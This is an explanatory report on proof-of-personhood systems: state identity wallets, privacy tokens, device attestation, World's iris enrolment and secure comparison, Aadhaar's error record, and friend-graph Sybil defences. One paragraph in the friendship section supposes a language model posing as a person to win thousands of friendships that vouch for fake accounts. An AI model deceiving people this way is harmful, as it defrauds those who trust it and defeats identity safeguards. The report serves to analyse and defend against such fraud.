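Adler and colleagues set out their requirements in words. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines similar ones mathematically and gives protocols that meet the definitions. Cryptographers can then prove, under stated assumptions, that a design has the promised privacy and resistance to Sybil attacks. The framework also adds a second kind of credential, which people issue to each other as evidence of real dealings and reputation. A seller could then show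 that she is one person and that others have done business with her. But trusted authorities still have to attest that each person is unique, and the proofs can't ensure that they check carefully. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes companies, universities and communities as issuers, each confirming that a holder is unique within its own group. Someone who belongs to two groups could presumably get a credential from each.

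### State identity documents

Most governments already keep a register of people, which an issuer can build on. The strength of the check depends on the document. Many passports and some national identity cards contain a chip with government-signed data, which is hard to fake. Many American identity cards have no such chip, so online checks often rely on a photograph or video of the card, and Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fake both. About 850 million people have no official identity document.

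A 2024 EU regulation obliges every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet, a phone app that can hold a driving licence or education records. The wallet's core is the person identification data, a signed record of who the holder is. According to Porcelli, EU rules require this record to be unique within each member state. That requirement does not seem to stop somebody who qualifies in two countries from having a record in each.

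A site can ask a wallet to prove that it holds this record without asking for a name or date of birth. That would be a simple proof of personhood, but it has three drawbacks:

- Sites that compare notes can recognise the same signed record, and so follow its holder from one to another.
- Only registered organisations may ask a wallet for anything, so every small forum would have to register.
- The wallet can give its holder a separate pseudonym for each site, but the current design lets her delete it and create another. A site that counts pseudonyms can therefore count the same person twice.

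Porcelli's scheme avoids the first two because only its issuer deals with the wallet. Because of the third, the scheme cannot yet cap the number of proofs each person gets.

The wallets are also late. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide them, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, expected practically no country to meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may explain why Ozols did not count the wallets that had already appeared. A site that wants to check EU wallets should plan to start some time in 2027. The wallet is optional, so the site should also keep another method for people who choose not to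 have one.

### Phone numbers, subscriptions and accounts

A site may not need to know that its visitors are different people if it can stop any one of them from making thousands of requests. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that a site can base such a limit on anything that a user already has and that an attacker cannot cheaply acquire in bulk. Its examples include phone numbers, paid subscriptions and long-held accounts.

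Tarre (2026), in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*, reported in June that Cloudflare was working with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge on a system of this kind, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). In July, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, published a more detailed design, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. Porcelli describes MoLE as the protocol work behind PACT. The design is an early draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has not adopted it.

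Many sites block people who use a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's network address, because the sites cannot tell them from bots. Under PACT, a woman who subscribes to a VPN would get into such a site as follows.

1. The VPN company acts as an "anchor" and gives her browser a small number of endorsements.
2. When she first visits a newspaper's site, her browser gives one endorsement to the "moderator", which controls access and may be the newspaper itself. The moderator learns that the endorsement came from an anchor it trusts, but not which one. It gives her browser a credential with a starting allowance.
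3. As she reads, the moderator raises or lowers the allowance according to her behaviour, without learning the total or being able to link her visits. If she abuses the site, it can refuse to renew the credential.

An AI agent could also use a person's credential, and that person would bear the consequences if the agent misbehaved. A visitor without an endorsement would face a CAPTCHA or a login page, as happens now.

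Hiding the anchor protects her privacy, since the newspaper does not need to know which services she pays for. But it also prevents the moderator from giving the holder of a costly subscription a larger starting allowance than someone with a free account. Mozilla accepts that the allowance has to suit the weakest anchor on the moderator's list. It also wants moderators to receive aggregate figures on how much abuse comes through each anchor, so that they can judge new ones. Mozilla warns that without such figures, sites may trust only a few familiar anchors, which would then become gatekeepers. The July draft has only a placeholder for this reporting.

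PACT does not count people, so one attacker can hold several endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that an attacker who holds E endorsements, and can make X requests before losing a credential, can make X × E requests in total. If a moderator catches abusers after 100 requests, someone with 20 endorsements can make 2,000. That would be a nuisance for a newspaper, but in the council's poll even one vote per endorsement would be enough to ruin the result. An attacker who stole an anchor's signing key could make unlimited endorsements.

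A subscription costs an attacker as much as it costs an honest user. Mozilla regards this as a strength, because someone who needs 10,000 subscriptions must pay for all of them, while Porcelli regards it as a weakness, because anyone willing to pay can have more than one. Who is right depends on how much an attacker can make from each extra identity. A spammer who makes ten cents per account will not buy a $5 subscription for each account, but a fraudster who can claim $200 per account will. Adler and colleagues side with Porcelli on phone numbers, noting that people can easily get virtual ones. They conclude that neither phone numbers nor email addresses are scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

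### Device makers

Device attestation proves to a website that a phone is genuine and runs approved software, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. Apple has used it since 2022 in its Private Access Tokens, which let Apple devices skip CAPTCHAs. A device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens, and sites cannot use them to link its owner's visits. Google proposed a broader scheme, Web Environment Integrity, which would also have told sites which browser a visitor was using, but abandoned it in 2023.

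Device attestation is convenient because the owner doesn't have to do anything, but it is weak proof of personhood. A family may share one tablet, a fraudster may own many phones, and software on a genuine phone can browse without anyone using it.

Mozilla's main objection is that attestation would give device makers power over who can use the web. If many sites required it, device makers would decide which operating systems could use the web, and people would have to buy hardware from a small group of companies. Under Google's plan, sites could also have admitted only browsers on an approved list, making it nearly impossible to launch a new browser. Mozilla has a stake in this, since its browser competes with Google's and Apple's, but the concern is reasonable. Douceur noted in 2002 that systems built on hardware keys depend on whoever issues the keys.

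The table compares these roots with two others that Adler and colleagues discuss, biometrics and networks of acquaintances.

| Root of trust | What it attests | How to get extra or false proofs | Who is left out | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State document | A government has this person in its register | Forge or steal documents; have an official invent people | People without papers, including many refugees | Governments |
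| Account, phone number or subscription | Somebody has this relationship with a company | Buy more of them, or steal the company's signing key | People with few accounts or little money | Large websites and moderators |
| Device attestation | A genuine device runs approved software | Buy more devices | People with old devices or independent software | Device makers |
| Iris or other biometric | This body has not enrolled before | Fool or tamper with the scanner | People who refuse a scan or whom it misreads | Whoever runs the scanners |
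| Acquaintances | Trusted members know this person | Join several separate circles | People who know few members | The first members |

### Should the state be the root?

Porcelli argues for the state because enrolment is the hardest part of any scheme, and the state has already done it. A private issuer would have to check millions of people again, ask them for sensitive information the state already has, and win their trust. If an independent issuer handed out anonymous proofs, the state would not learn which sites people visit.

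Critics doubt that governments will build the wallets so carefully. Digital rights groups warn in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Even in Porcelli's scheme, a government that ran the issuer or obtained its records would know who had collected proofs and how often, but not where they had used them.

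An issuer can still revoke a person's identity data even when the cryptography is good. Suppose that proofs last for one epoch, a calendar month, and a government cancels a journalist's identity data on the 10th. The proofs on her phone still work until the end of the month, but she cannot get more, so she then loses access to every site that requires them. Porcelli acknowledges this power and points out that the epoch limits it, but the epoch only delays the journalist's exclusion. Longer epochs would give her more time but would also let a thief use stolen proofs for longer.

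Governments can already cancel passports. If they also issued proof of personhood, cancelling it could stop somebody from reading the news or joining a discussion. Private issuers can cut people off too, and most customers of a phone company, for example, have less recourse than citizens of a democracy, who can go to court or vote against the government. Adler and colleagues worry most about issuers that lack such checks, including both authoritarian governments and companies.

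The danger therefore depends largely on how many sites insist on the state's proof, since revocation is only an inconvenience if most of them accept an alternative. Porcelli reports that MoLE lets a browser use a digital identity document as an endorsement alongside other kinds, which could make it easier for sites to accept alternatives. But a moderator that accepts both passports and free email accounts, without knowing which one a visitor used, cannot give a passport holder more initial trust than an email account deserves, so a site that needs a strict count of people cannot get the full benefit of both.

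### A forum, a benefit and a bank

A discussion forum mainly needs to stop one person from posing as many people and to keep banned users out. It can tolerate a few duplicate accounts, but it would lose some of its most valuable contributors if dissidents feared that a government could identify or silence them. It should therefore accept several roots and let people read without any proof. The maximum number of verified accounts per person is the sum of the issuers' limits, so three issuers with a limit of one each allow three accounts. If the forum's only problem is spam, endorsements like those in PACT would be enough once browsers support them. The forum should not count these endorsements as votes in a poll, because a person with 20 subscriptions could vote 20 times.

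A government that pays every adult resident €200 once has much less room for error. With three unconnected issuers, somebody could collect €600, and a phone number costs far less than the payment someone could claim with it. The government should use its own register as the only root. This gives it little new power over the benefit, since it already decides who is entitled. It should match each claim to an entry in the register rather than to a wallet pseudonym, because a claimant could replace the pseudonym and claim again. People without documents or a smartphone may need the money most, so the government also needs staff who can check them in person and record the payment in the same register. An aid agency working among refugees may have no such register and would then need another root.

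A bank has to know who each customer is, and an anonymous personhood credential is designed to hide that. Uniqueness matters less, because a customer may legitimately have several accounts. The bank should ask for a state-issued identity document and check the government's digital signature on the chip or in the digital wallet, since AI can fake a selfie with a driving licence. Device attestation can then help the bank notice logins from an unfamiliar phone. The bank should also accept more than one kind of document. India's Supreme Court, for example, has ruled that banks may not require customers to provide details from Aadhaar, the country's biometric identity system, to open an account.

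## Enrolling people by iris or face

An aid agency with no register of refugees, or a website with users in a hundred countries, can tell people apart by their bodies, since it cannot ask a state to count them. World, formerly Worldcoin, does this by photographing people's irises, the coloured rings around their pupils, with a device called the Orb. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, develops the system.

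About 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, and they have used their credentials about 450 million times. Some reports confuse the two numbers, such as Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, which gives World 450 million users. The same outlet's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* had reported 18 million users and 150 million uses in April, so either use has tripled since then or the company now counts it differently.

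### A visit to the Orb

Suppose a student wants a World ID, which is World's credential.

1. She installs an app on her phone, which creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. She looks into an Orb, which photographs her face and eyes. Its cameras work from several angles and in several bands of light, according to Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci-fi dystopia*, which makes it harder to fool with a printed photograph or a screen. This is the liveness check.
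3. Software labels each pixel as iris, pupil, eyelash and so on, and rejects blurred images. It then unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, so that the size of her pupil and the tilt of her head make little difference.
4. Filters look for lines and edges in the texture at each point of a grid and record two bits per point. The result is an iris code of 12,800 bits for each eye. A second string of bits, the mask, marks the parts that an eyelid or eyelash covered.
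5. Several outside organisations receive her codes in encrypted pieces and together compare them with the codes of everyone who has enrolled.
6. If nobody matches, her codes join the database and she gets her credential. She can later prove that she holds a valid key without showing which one.

Under Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), the Orb keeps the pictures only for the seconds this takes. It sends a signed and encrypted copy to her phone, then deletes its own.

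According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of part of World's white paper, the Orb is the only component of the system that has to be trustworthy. The comparison in step 5 only checks whether a new code resembles one already enrolled. Somebody who extracted an Orb's signing key could therefore submit 10,000 invented codes, and nearly all of them would pass, because a random code almost never resembles a real person's.

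### Comparing two iris codes

Two photographs of the same eye never produce exactly the same code, since the light, the pupil and the eyelashes all change. The software therefore measures what share of the bits differ:

distance = bits that differ ÷ bits that neither mask excludes

If 10,000 bits are comparable and 2,000 of them differ, the distance is 0.2. Codes from two different eyes match on about half their bits by chance, so their distance averages 0.5. The student may have tilted her head, so the software also tries 31 slightly rotated versions of her code and keeps the closest match. This lowers the average distance for different eyes to 0.45.

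Two iris codes count as coming from the same eye if the distance between them is below a threshold. An older version of World's white paper, reproduced in WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, places that threshold somewhere between 0.3 and 0.38. It gives a typical distance between two pictures of one eye of 0.08 within a session and 0.2 when the sessions are weeks apart. Pictures of the same eye generally give a distance below 0.3, and the chance that two different eyes come closer than 0.38 is 1.6 in 10 million.

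### One person against 18 million

That chance would be excellent for unlocking a phone, where the software compares one face or eye with one stored record. At enrolment, the student needs to avoid a false match with every person in the database. If the false match rate is p and N people have enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly refuses her is

1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly N × p when the result is small.

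This illustration assumes the same independent chance of error in every comparison among 18 million people, who form about 162 trillion pairs.

| False match rate | Chance of wrongly refusing the next applicant | Expected false pairs in the whole database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Almost 100% | 162 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.8% | 162,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.002% | 162 |
| 1 in 40 trillion | 0.00005% | 4 |

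When the database doubles, the next applicant's risk of a false match doubles and the total number of falsely matched pairs quadruples. If all 8 billion people applied, even a false match rate of one in 40 trillion comparisons would produce about 800,000 such pairs.

Someone who tries to enrol twice should match only one stored record, her own, so her chance of going undetected doesn't depend on how many others have enrolled. A lower threshold protects honest newcomers but makes her more likely to succeed.

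Using both eyes raises the same conflict. World could refuse an applicant if either eye matches somebody's, or only if both do. WorldDAO cites a leading NEC algorithm that, for a single eye, misses 4.5% of true matches at a false match rate of one in 100 million. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the either-eye rule would miss only 0.2% of repeat applicants but refuse about 30% of honest newcomers to a database of 18 million, while the both-eyes rule would miss 8.8% of repeat applicants and refuse almost no honest newcomers. World's white paper concludes that a system for billions of people needs the both-eyes rule, but under that rule someone trying to enroll twice has to spoil the scan of only one eye.

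### How often real systems err

The white paper claims a false match rate of one in 40 trillion. The figure seems to come from squaring the rate for one eye, 1.6 in 10 million, which gives about one in 39 trillion. Squaring is valid only if false matches in the two eyes are independent. Poor scans could make them dependent, because a person who squints leaves fewer bits to compare in both eyes.

World's own test compared 2.5 million pairs of images and produced no errors. But the images came from only 303 people, who form fewer than 46,000 different pairs of people. Even if all 2.5 million comparisons had been independent, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about one in 800,000.

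The evidence for iris codes in general is better. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005) compared 632,500 iris images from a border-crossing programme in the Middle East, using the algorithms of John Daugman, who introduced iris codes. With reasonable thresholds, the false match rate was below one in 200 billion. At that rate, the student's risk of a false match among 18 million people would be under 0.01%.

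An enrolment system can make false matches, and it can also fail to find someone who has already enrolled. *IREX 10*, an ongoing test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures both errors. The first four rows below show NIST's results for one algorithm in May 2026. The last row covers India's Aadhaar, which takes ten fingerprints and two iris scans. UIDAI (2012), the authority that runs Aadhaar, calculated the share of missed duplicates from 84 million enrolments. The false match figure comes from slides by Nadhamuni, UIDAI's head of technology.

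| System | People enrolled | Newcomers falsely matched | Repeat applicants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, two eyes | 500,000 | 1% | 0.51% |
| NIST, two eyes, stricter | 500,000 | 0.1% | 0.61% |
| NIST, one eye | 500,000 | 1% | 1.2% |
| NIST, one eye, stricter | 500,000 | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Aadhaar | 84 million | 0.057% | 0.035% |

NIST's false match rates are for whole searches of half a million people, which makes them look far worse than World's. At the same thresholds, searching 18 million enrolled people would raise a 1% rate to about 30% and a 0.1% rate to about 3.5%. An issuer would therefore need even stricter thresholds. With two eyes, this seems unlikely to cause many more misses, since cutting false matches tenfold hardly raised the share of misses. Daugman's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, from the University of Cambridge, similarly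 argues that very small distances between different eyes are so rare that a tiny change in the threshold can make up for a much larger database.

According to NIST, most misses come from people who blinked, moved or looked away, and dropping the worst 1% of searches cut misses by almost 20%. The Orb can retake a poor picture, and World says its images have far higher resolution than those of typical scanners, so the Orb may well do better than the algorithms in NIST's test. But someone who wants a second World ID has a reason to spoil the scan, which people in the test did not.

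### Comparing codes that nobody can see

World used to keep whole iris codes. According to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system*, it moved them in 2024 to a system that splits each code into pieces, and deleted the old system. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes how three parties can compare the split codes using secure multiparty computation.

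The system first writes each bit of a code as 1 or −1, or as 0 if the mask excludes it. Suppose one bit is 1. The system picks a random number, say 7, and imagines a line that starts at 1 and rises by 7 with every step. The first party gets the line's height after one step, which is 8. The second gets 15 and the third 22. The 8 alone reveals nothing, because a line that started at −1 and rose by 9 would also reach it. (The real system uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the size of a number gives no hint either.)

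To compare two codes, the parties multiply them bit by bit and add the products. Bits that agree add 1, bits that differ subtract 1, and masked bits add nothing. If 10,000 bits are comparable and 3,800 differ, the total is 6,200 − 3,800 = 2,400. If the threshold were 0.38, any total above 24% of the number of comparable bits would be a match.

Each party can multiply and add its own pieces locally. The product of two straight lines is a parabola, and three points determine a parabola, so the three parties' results together determine the total. The parties keep even this total hidden while they test it against the threshold in further rounds of messages, and the only output is whether anybody matched.

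Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion comparisons a second with eight Nvidia H100 chips per party. Checking the student's two eyes, in 31 rotations each, requires 62 comparisons with every enrolled person, or 1.1 billion for 18 million people. At that speed, this would take about a quarter of a second. Inversed Tech's *Biometric security at any scale* describes a newer search method that skips most of the stored codes. World has begun to introduce this method. Such searches are approximate, so they may occasionally miss a duplicate that a full comparison would find.

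The weakness is that any two of the three parties could collude, pooling their pieces to rebuild every iris code in the database, because two points are enough to determine a line. A hacker who broke into two of them could do the same. The codes come without names or photographs, but anyone who had them and a good picture of the student's eyes could find out whether she had enrolled, and she couldn't replace her irises as she could a stolen password.

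Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the operators of the computers as the blockchain company Nethermind and university groups in Erlangen-Nuremberg, South Korea and Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of them. In a statement quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the company says that technology and contracts both prevent the three outside parties from sharing data. The mathematics in the published protocol protects the data only against a party acting alone, so if two cooperate, users have to rely on the contracts.

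The protocol also assumes that all three parties follow the rules. A party that sent false numbers might make a returning applicant look new. Bloemen and colleagues write that their protocols can be adapted to withstand this.

### Between the check and the credential

A correct comparison does not guarantee one credential per person, because the issuer still has to store the new code and grant the credential. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives three examples of how somebody could exploit the gap between these steps.

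- An applicant submits her real code for the check and a blank one for storage. The database then has no record of her, and she can enrol again.
- An applicant opens two sessions at once. She is not yet in the database when either check runs, so both correctly find her to be new, and she gets two credentials.
- A computer that updates the database discards the new entry and reports success.

BioBind closes the gap by tying the code the issuer checks, the code it stores and the credential to a single scan. It also cancels a session if anyone else has enrolled since the check began, so an honest person who applies at the same time as somebody else may have to start again. The prototype blocked every attack Wang and colleagues tried, but part of it was simulated, and they have not yet joined all the components into a working system.

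Wang and colleagues did not audit World's live service, and the documents they examined do not show whether it has this gap. Two features of World's design should help. It stores the same pieces it used in the check, which makes the blank-code trick harder. Bloemen and colleagues' system also compares the 32 people in each batch with one another, so it would catch two sessions in the same batch. Catching sessions in different batches would require another safeguard.

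Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025), a review of code for splitting iris codes, reports that the code did not check the slope of the line, an omission that would have allowed multiple sign-ups.

### Selfies and official documents

Someone who lives far from an Orb can still get a weaker World ID. World offers three levels of assurance, based on a selfie, an official identity document or an Orb scan, in order from lowest to highest. Each site chooses which level to require. The selfie level, called Selfie Check, combines face recognition with a liveness check. It can give a site some evidence that a live person is there, but faces are much worse than irises for making sure each person is counted only once.

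Wang and colleagues tested whether face recognition could detect people enrolling twice, using a public model from 2018 and celebrity photographs from the web. At the model's original threshold, the system wrongly flagged 83% of newcomers as duplicates when only 1,645 people had enrolled. A threshold strict enough for a million people would have missed more than 60% of those enrolling again. Newer models and better photographs would lower both error rates, but the rates would have to fall enormously for the system to count 18 million people.

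In another test, 98 people tried to enrol again with changes such as glasses, covered eyes or a different expression. Only 1.8% of the attempts succeeded, but the test used a threshold that allowed one false match in every 10,000 comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, a system with that threshold would have wrongly turned away practically every newcomer.

Faces work better for checking that somebody is the same person as before. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* describes Face Authentication, in which the student's phone compares a new selfie with the picture of her face that the Orb sent it. The phone compares only these two pictures, so the size of the database doesn't matter. The check can expose a thief who has her phone, but it adds no evidence that she enrolled only once. To repeat the iris check, she would have to go back to an Orb. Wang and colleagues also describe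 a draft design in which a protected area of a cloud server compares the faces, so her picture would leave her phone and she would have to trust the server.

### When enrolment goes wrong

Aadhaar has by far the longer record of what happens after enrollment. By March 2019 it had issued about 1.1 billion numbers after biometric checks, according to *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India.

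If the system mistakes an honest newcomer for somebody else, it flags them as a duplicate, just as it would a cheat. Staff had to clear 8.9 million of Aadhaar's applicants, about 0.8%, by hand. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, had estimated that mistaken matches would be ten times as likely for the last tenth of the population to enrol as for the first. Even a correct match does not prove bad intent. Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* reported in 2012 that only about 10% of the people whom Aadhaar rejected as duplicates were trying to cheat. Most of the others had applied again hoping to get their number sooner.

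Aadhaar's staff can check the records and reverse an automated decision. World's privacy protections make this harder, because the comparison shows only that the student's scan matched somebody's, and she has the only copy of her pictures. If she thinks the refusal is a mistake, she will probably need another scan, which may well give the same result.

Duplicate accounts are harder to notice, since the person who has two rarely complains. India had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate Aadhaar numbers by November 2019. If the system had missed only 0.035% of repeat applications, the rate reported in 2012, that many duplicates would have required about 1.4 billion repeat applications, more than all the Aadhaar numbers issued by then. The 2012 rate evidently did not hold for all later enrollments. UIDAI told the auditor that poor-quality biometrics could lead to duplicates. Aadhaar had also enrolled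 115 million children under five without any biometric check. Residents of the Bengaluru region were still reporting duplicates, which the auditor took as evidence that UIDAI's automatic search was missing some. The auditor also found that different residents there had received numbers with the same biometric data.

Some people have no usable biometrics. UIDAI put the share who could not enrol by machine at 0.14%, which would be about 25,000 people in a system the size of World's. The number could be higher for an iris-only system, because Aadhaar can use fingerprints when it cannot read someone's eyes. By March 2019, Aadhaar had given numbers to 569,196 residents without any biometrics. An issuer that relies on irises needs a similar exception for people whose eyes it cannot read, and has to guard it closely because anyone who wants a second credential will try to use it.

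## Enrolling people through acquaintances, live tests and gatherings

If a scanner cannot read someone's irises, an issuer can instead rely on relatives and colleagues who know that she is one person. It can also have everyone take a test or gather in halls at the same time, because nobody can be in two places at once. Douceur's proof rules out relying only on members to vouch for newcomers, so each method needs something that an attacker cannot easily multiply.

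### Counting friendships instead of accounts

An attacker can create a million fake accounts and make them all friends with each other. Making them friends with real people is harder, because a real person has to agree each time. If we draw each account as a dot and each friendship as a line, or edge, the fakes form a region with few edges to the real accounts, however many fakes there are.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses this idea in a defence that works without a central authority and without any participant seeing the whole network. A friend here means someone, such as a relative or colleague, whom a person trusts not to run fake accounts. People pass lists of names from friend to friend along fixed paths called random routes.

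In a small example, five people are linked in a row, each a friend of the next: Mallory, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan. Mallory runs a thousand fake accounts, and her friendship with Ana is the only edge between the fakes and the honest people. Routes here are two steps long, so each list has room for two names.

1. Everyone decides once, at random, which friend will receive the lists that arrive from each other friend. Lists from two different friends never leave in the same direction. In this row, a list that comes from the left always continues to the right, and the reverse.
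2. Mallory sends Ana a list with two invented names, Fake 1 and Fake 2. Ana moves them down a place, writes her own name at the top and sends the list to Ben. Fake 2 drops off the end, so Ben receives "Ana, Fake 1".
3. Ben does the same, and Cara receives "Ben, Ana".
4. Dan wants to know whether to accept Ana. His route runs left through Cara and Ben, and hers runs right through Ben and Cara. Because the routes meet, Dan asks Cara whether Ana is on her list. She is, so he accepts her.
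5. Dan also accepts Fake 1, because it is on Ben's list. He rejects Mallory's other 999 accounts, since neither Ben nor Cara has a record of them.

The real lists hold cryptographic keys instead of names, so Mallory cannot pose as Ana. In a simulated network of a million people, the routes were about 2,000 steps long. People also send a separate route through each friend and accept a newcomer only if at least half of those routes accept the newcomer. This protects someone when one of their routes strays among the fakes. For a route of w steps in a network of n honest people with g crossing edges, the average chance of straying is at most g × w ÷ n. With 50 crossing edges and 2,000 steps in a network of a million, the chance is at most 10%.

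Honest people's routes are more likely to meet if they are long, but long routes also leave more room on the lists for fakes. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues therefore replaced the long routes with many short ones. If each person has enough short routes, two people's routes will probably coincide somewhere, much as two people in a fairly small group will probably share a birthday.

In a network of n people, the number of fakes accepted per crossing edge grows in proportion to √n × log n for SybilGuard and to log n for SybilLimit. The ratio between these is √n, or 1,000 for a million people, but the formulas omit constant factors. In simulation, SybilLimit's improvement over SybilGuard was nearly 200-fold.

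| In a network of a million people | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of fakes per crossing edge | √n × log n | log n |
| Fakes per crossing edge in simulation | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Crossing edges needed for fakes to outnumber people | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

### Do real networks look like this?

Both designs assume that the honest part of the network is fast-mixing. In a fast-mixing network of a million people, if each person who receives a message passes it to a random friend, its position after 10 or 20 moves reveals almost nothing about where it started. If people instead form cliques with few links between them, the message stays in one clique for a long time, and the short routes of people in different cliques may not meet.

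Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database that shows which computer scientists have written papers together. They concluded that all three mix well within 10 to 20 steps. *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, 2010) measured mixing directly and found it much slower. LiveJournal needed at least 1,500 to 2,500 steps, and DBLP, YouTube and Facebook needed 100 to 400. Networks whose members know each other well, such as physicists who write papers together, tended to mix slowly. This is a problem for SybilGuard, which needs the kind of trust found among people who know each other well.

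Mohaisen and colleagues also objected that the SybilLimit tests had left out people with few links. Leaving them out makes a network mix faster, but they are the people the method is most likely to reject. Mixing time describes the worst starting point, however, and most people in the physics networks did better, though they still needed more than the 10 or 15 steps that SybilLimit used. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) argues that real networks very often mix fast and cites evidence that even networks like DBLP do so on average. These findings are compatible if the method works for most people but not for those at the edges of the network.

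*SoK*, a 2013 review by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, describes real networks as tight communities with loose connections between them. It recommends that each user rank others by how well the network connects them to her and accept only as many as she needs, rather than try to judge every account. Neighbours who lend each other tools could use this method, but an issuer that wants to count everyone in a country could not.

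### When friendship becomes cheap

The other assumption is that attackers struggle to befriend real users. There was already discouraging evidence in 2011, when Yang, Wilson and colleagues published *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, a study of about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had caught. More than 70% were not friends with any other fake account. The largest connected group had 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 links to one another and 9.8 million to real users, so software looking for a closed cluster of fakes would have missed it.

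Other users accepted 26% of the friend requests sent by a sample of 1,000 fake accounts, compared with 79% for normal accounts. Many of the fakes used photographs of attractive young people and approached popular users, who are less selective about whom they accept. Renren friendships are much weaker than the ties between relatives and colleagues that SybilGuard relies on, and people would presumably be more careful if they had to vouch for someone.

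Alvisi and colleagues simulated how many friendships an attacker needs to hide fake accounts among real ones. They took a Facebook network of 63,392 people, added a copy made up of fakes, and attempted about 817,000 friendships between the two. When 1% of the attempts succeeded, the bottleneck between people and fakes was easy to see. Conductance, which measures how well connected a network is at its narrowest point, fell from 0.020 to 0.005. When 10% succeeded, conductance stayed at 0.020. A 10% success rate gave each fake only about 1.3 real friends on average, and Renren's fakes had a rate well above that.

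Those attackers used simple software and other people's charm. A language model that passes for a person in a five-minute chat can write to thousands of people at once and keep it up for months. It is not yet known whether people would vouch for friends they made this way, but such software could make fakes much cheaper. Suppose a swindler spends $50 worth of time on each friendship, and each friendship gets ten fakes accepted, as in the SybilLimit simulation. Each fake then costs $5, or ten cents if software can win the same friendship for $1.

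Better detection may not help for long. Yang and colleagues caught almost 99% of the fakes in their sample with simple rules about how fast an account sends requests, how many of them people accept, and whether its friends know each other. A program could evade these rules by sending fewer requests and befriending whole circles of people. A safer rule is to count only friendships between people who have met in person. Yu and colleagues suggested that friends exchange their secret keys by phone, which made sense before software could imitate a voice. Requiring a meeting once again makes friendships hard to fake, but it also slows the network's growth and excludes friends who live far apart.

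### BrightID and Proof of Humanity

BrightID, an app that dates from 2018, verifies people through their acquaintances. According to Aura's *Prove you're human. Not who you are*, its current service relies on friends and family and doesn't require official documents or biometric scans. Users can then show the result to any app that accepts it.

BrightID users have lost one place where its checks were useful. Human Passport, a service that combines different kinds of evidence into a score for how likely someone is to be a unique person, used to award points to users who scanned a code with the BrightID app. A second crypto wallet linked to the same BrightID earned no points. According to Human Passport's *BrightID Stamp*, BrightID has not counted towards the score since a revision in January 2026. The change doesn't prove that BrightID's checks are bad.

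Proof of Humanity adds a deposit and an online court to the vouching, as *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes. An applicant submits a video of herself and the deposit, and at least one verified member vouches for her. Any verified member then has several days to challenge the application. If the court, Kleros, agrees that the application breaks the rules, the challenger takes the deposit. Otherwise the applicant gets it back and joins the register. Members receive tokens as a basic income and can vote on how the system is run, although it has moved away from one vote per person.

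The deposit pays members to look for fakes, which a plain network of friends does not. But somebody without savings may have to borrow the money to enroll. A challenger can also win only by spotting something wrong. An AI-generated video of a person who has never existed will not resemble any earlier applicant, so the need for someone to vouch for the applicant may be the only real obstacle. Ohlhaver and colleagues say that people have repeatedly exploited the system, citing a Kleros case in which a challenger accused a member of running extra identities.

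### Idena's simultaneous tests

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, used live tests instead of vouching or videos. Every one to three weeks, all participants had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other participants. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story. A very quick person might have kept up two accounts, or rarely three. Bots did not pass the tests between August 2019 and May 2022, although the image models of 2026 would be much harder to stop.

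Participants earned Idena's own currency for passing the tests and for running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. Each person was meant to have one node, one vote and an equal chance to earn. To discourage people from selling accounts, Idena locked a fifth of each account's earnings inside it. Withdrawing that money cancelled the account, and a seller who had kept a copy of the secret key could do this after the sale, so people had good reason not to buy accounts.

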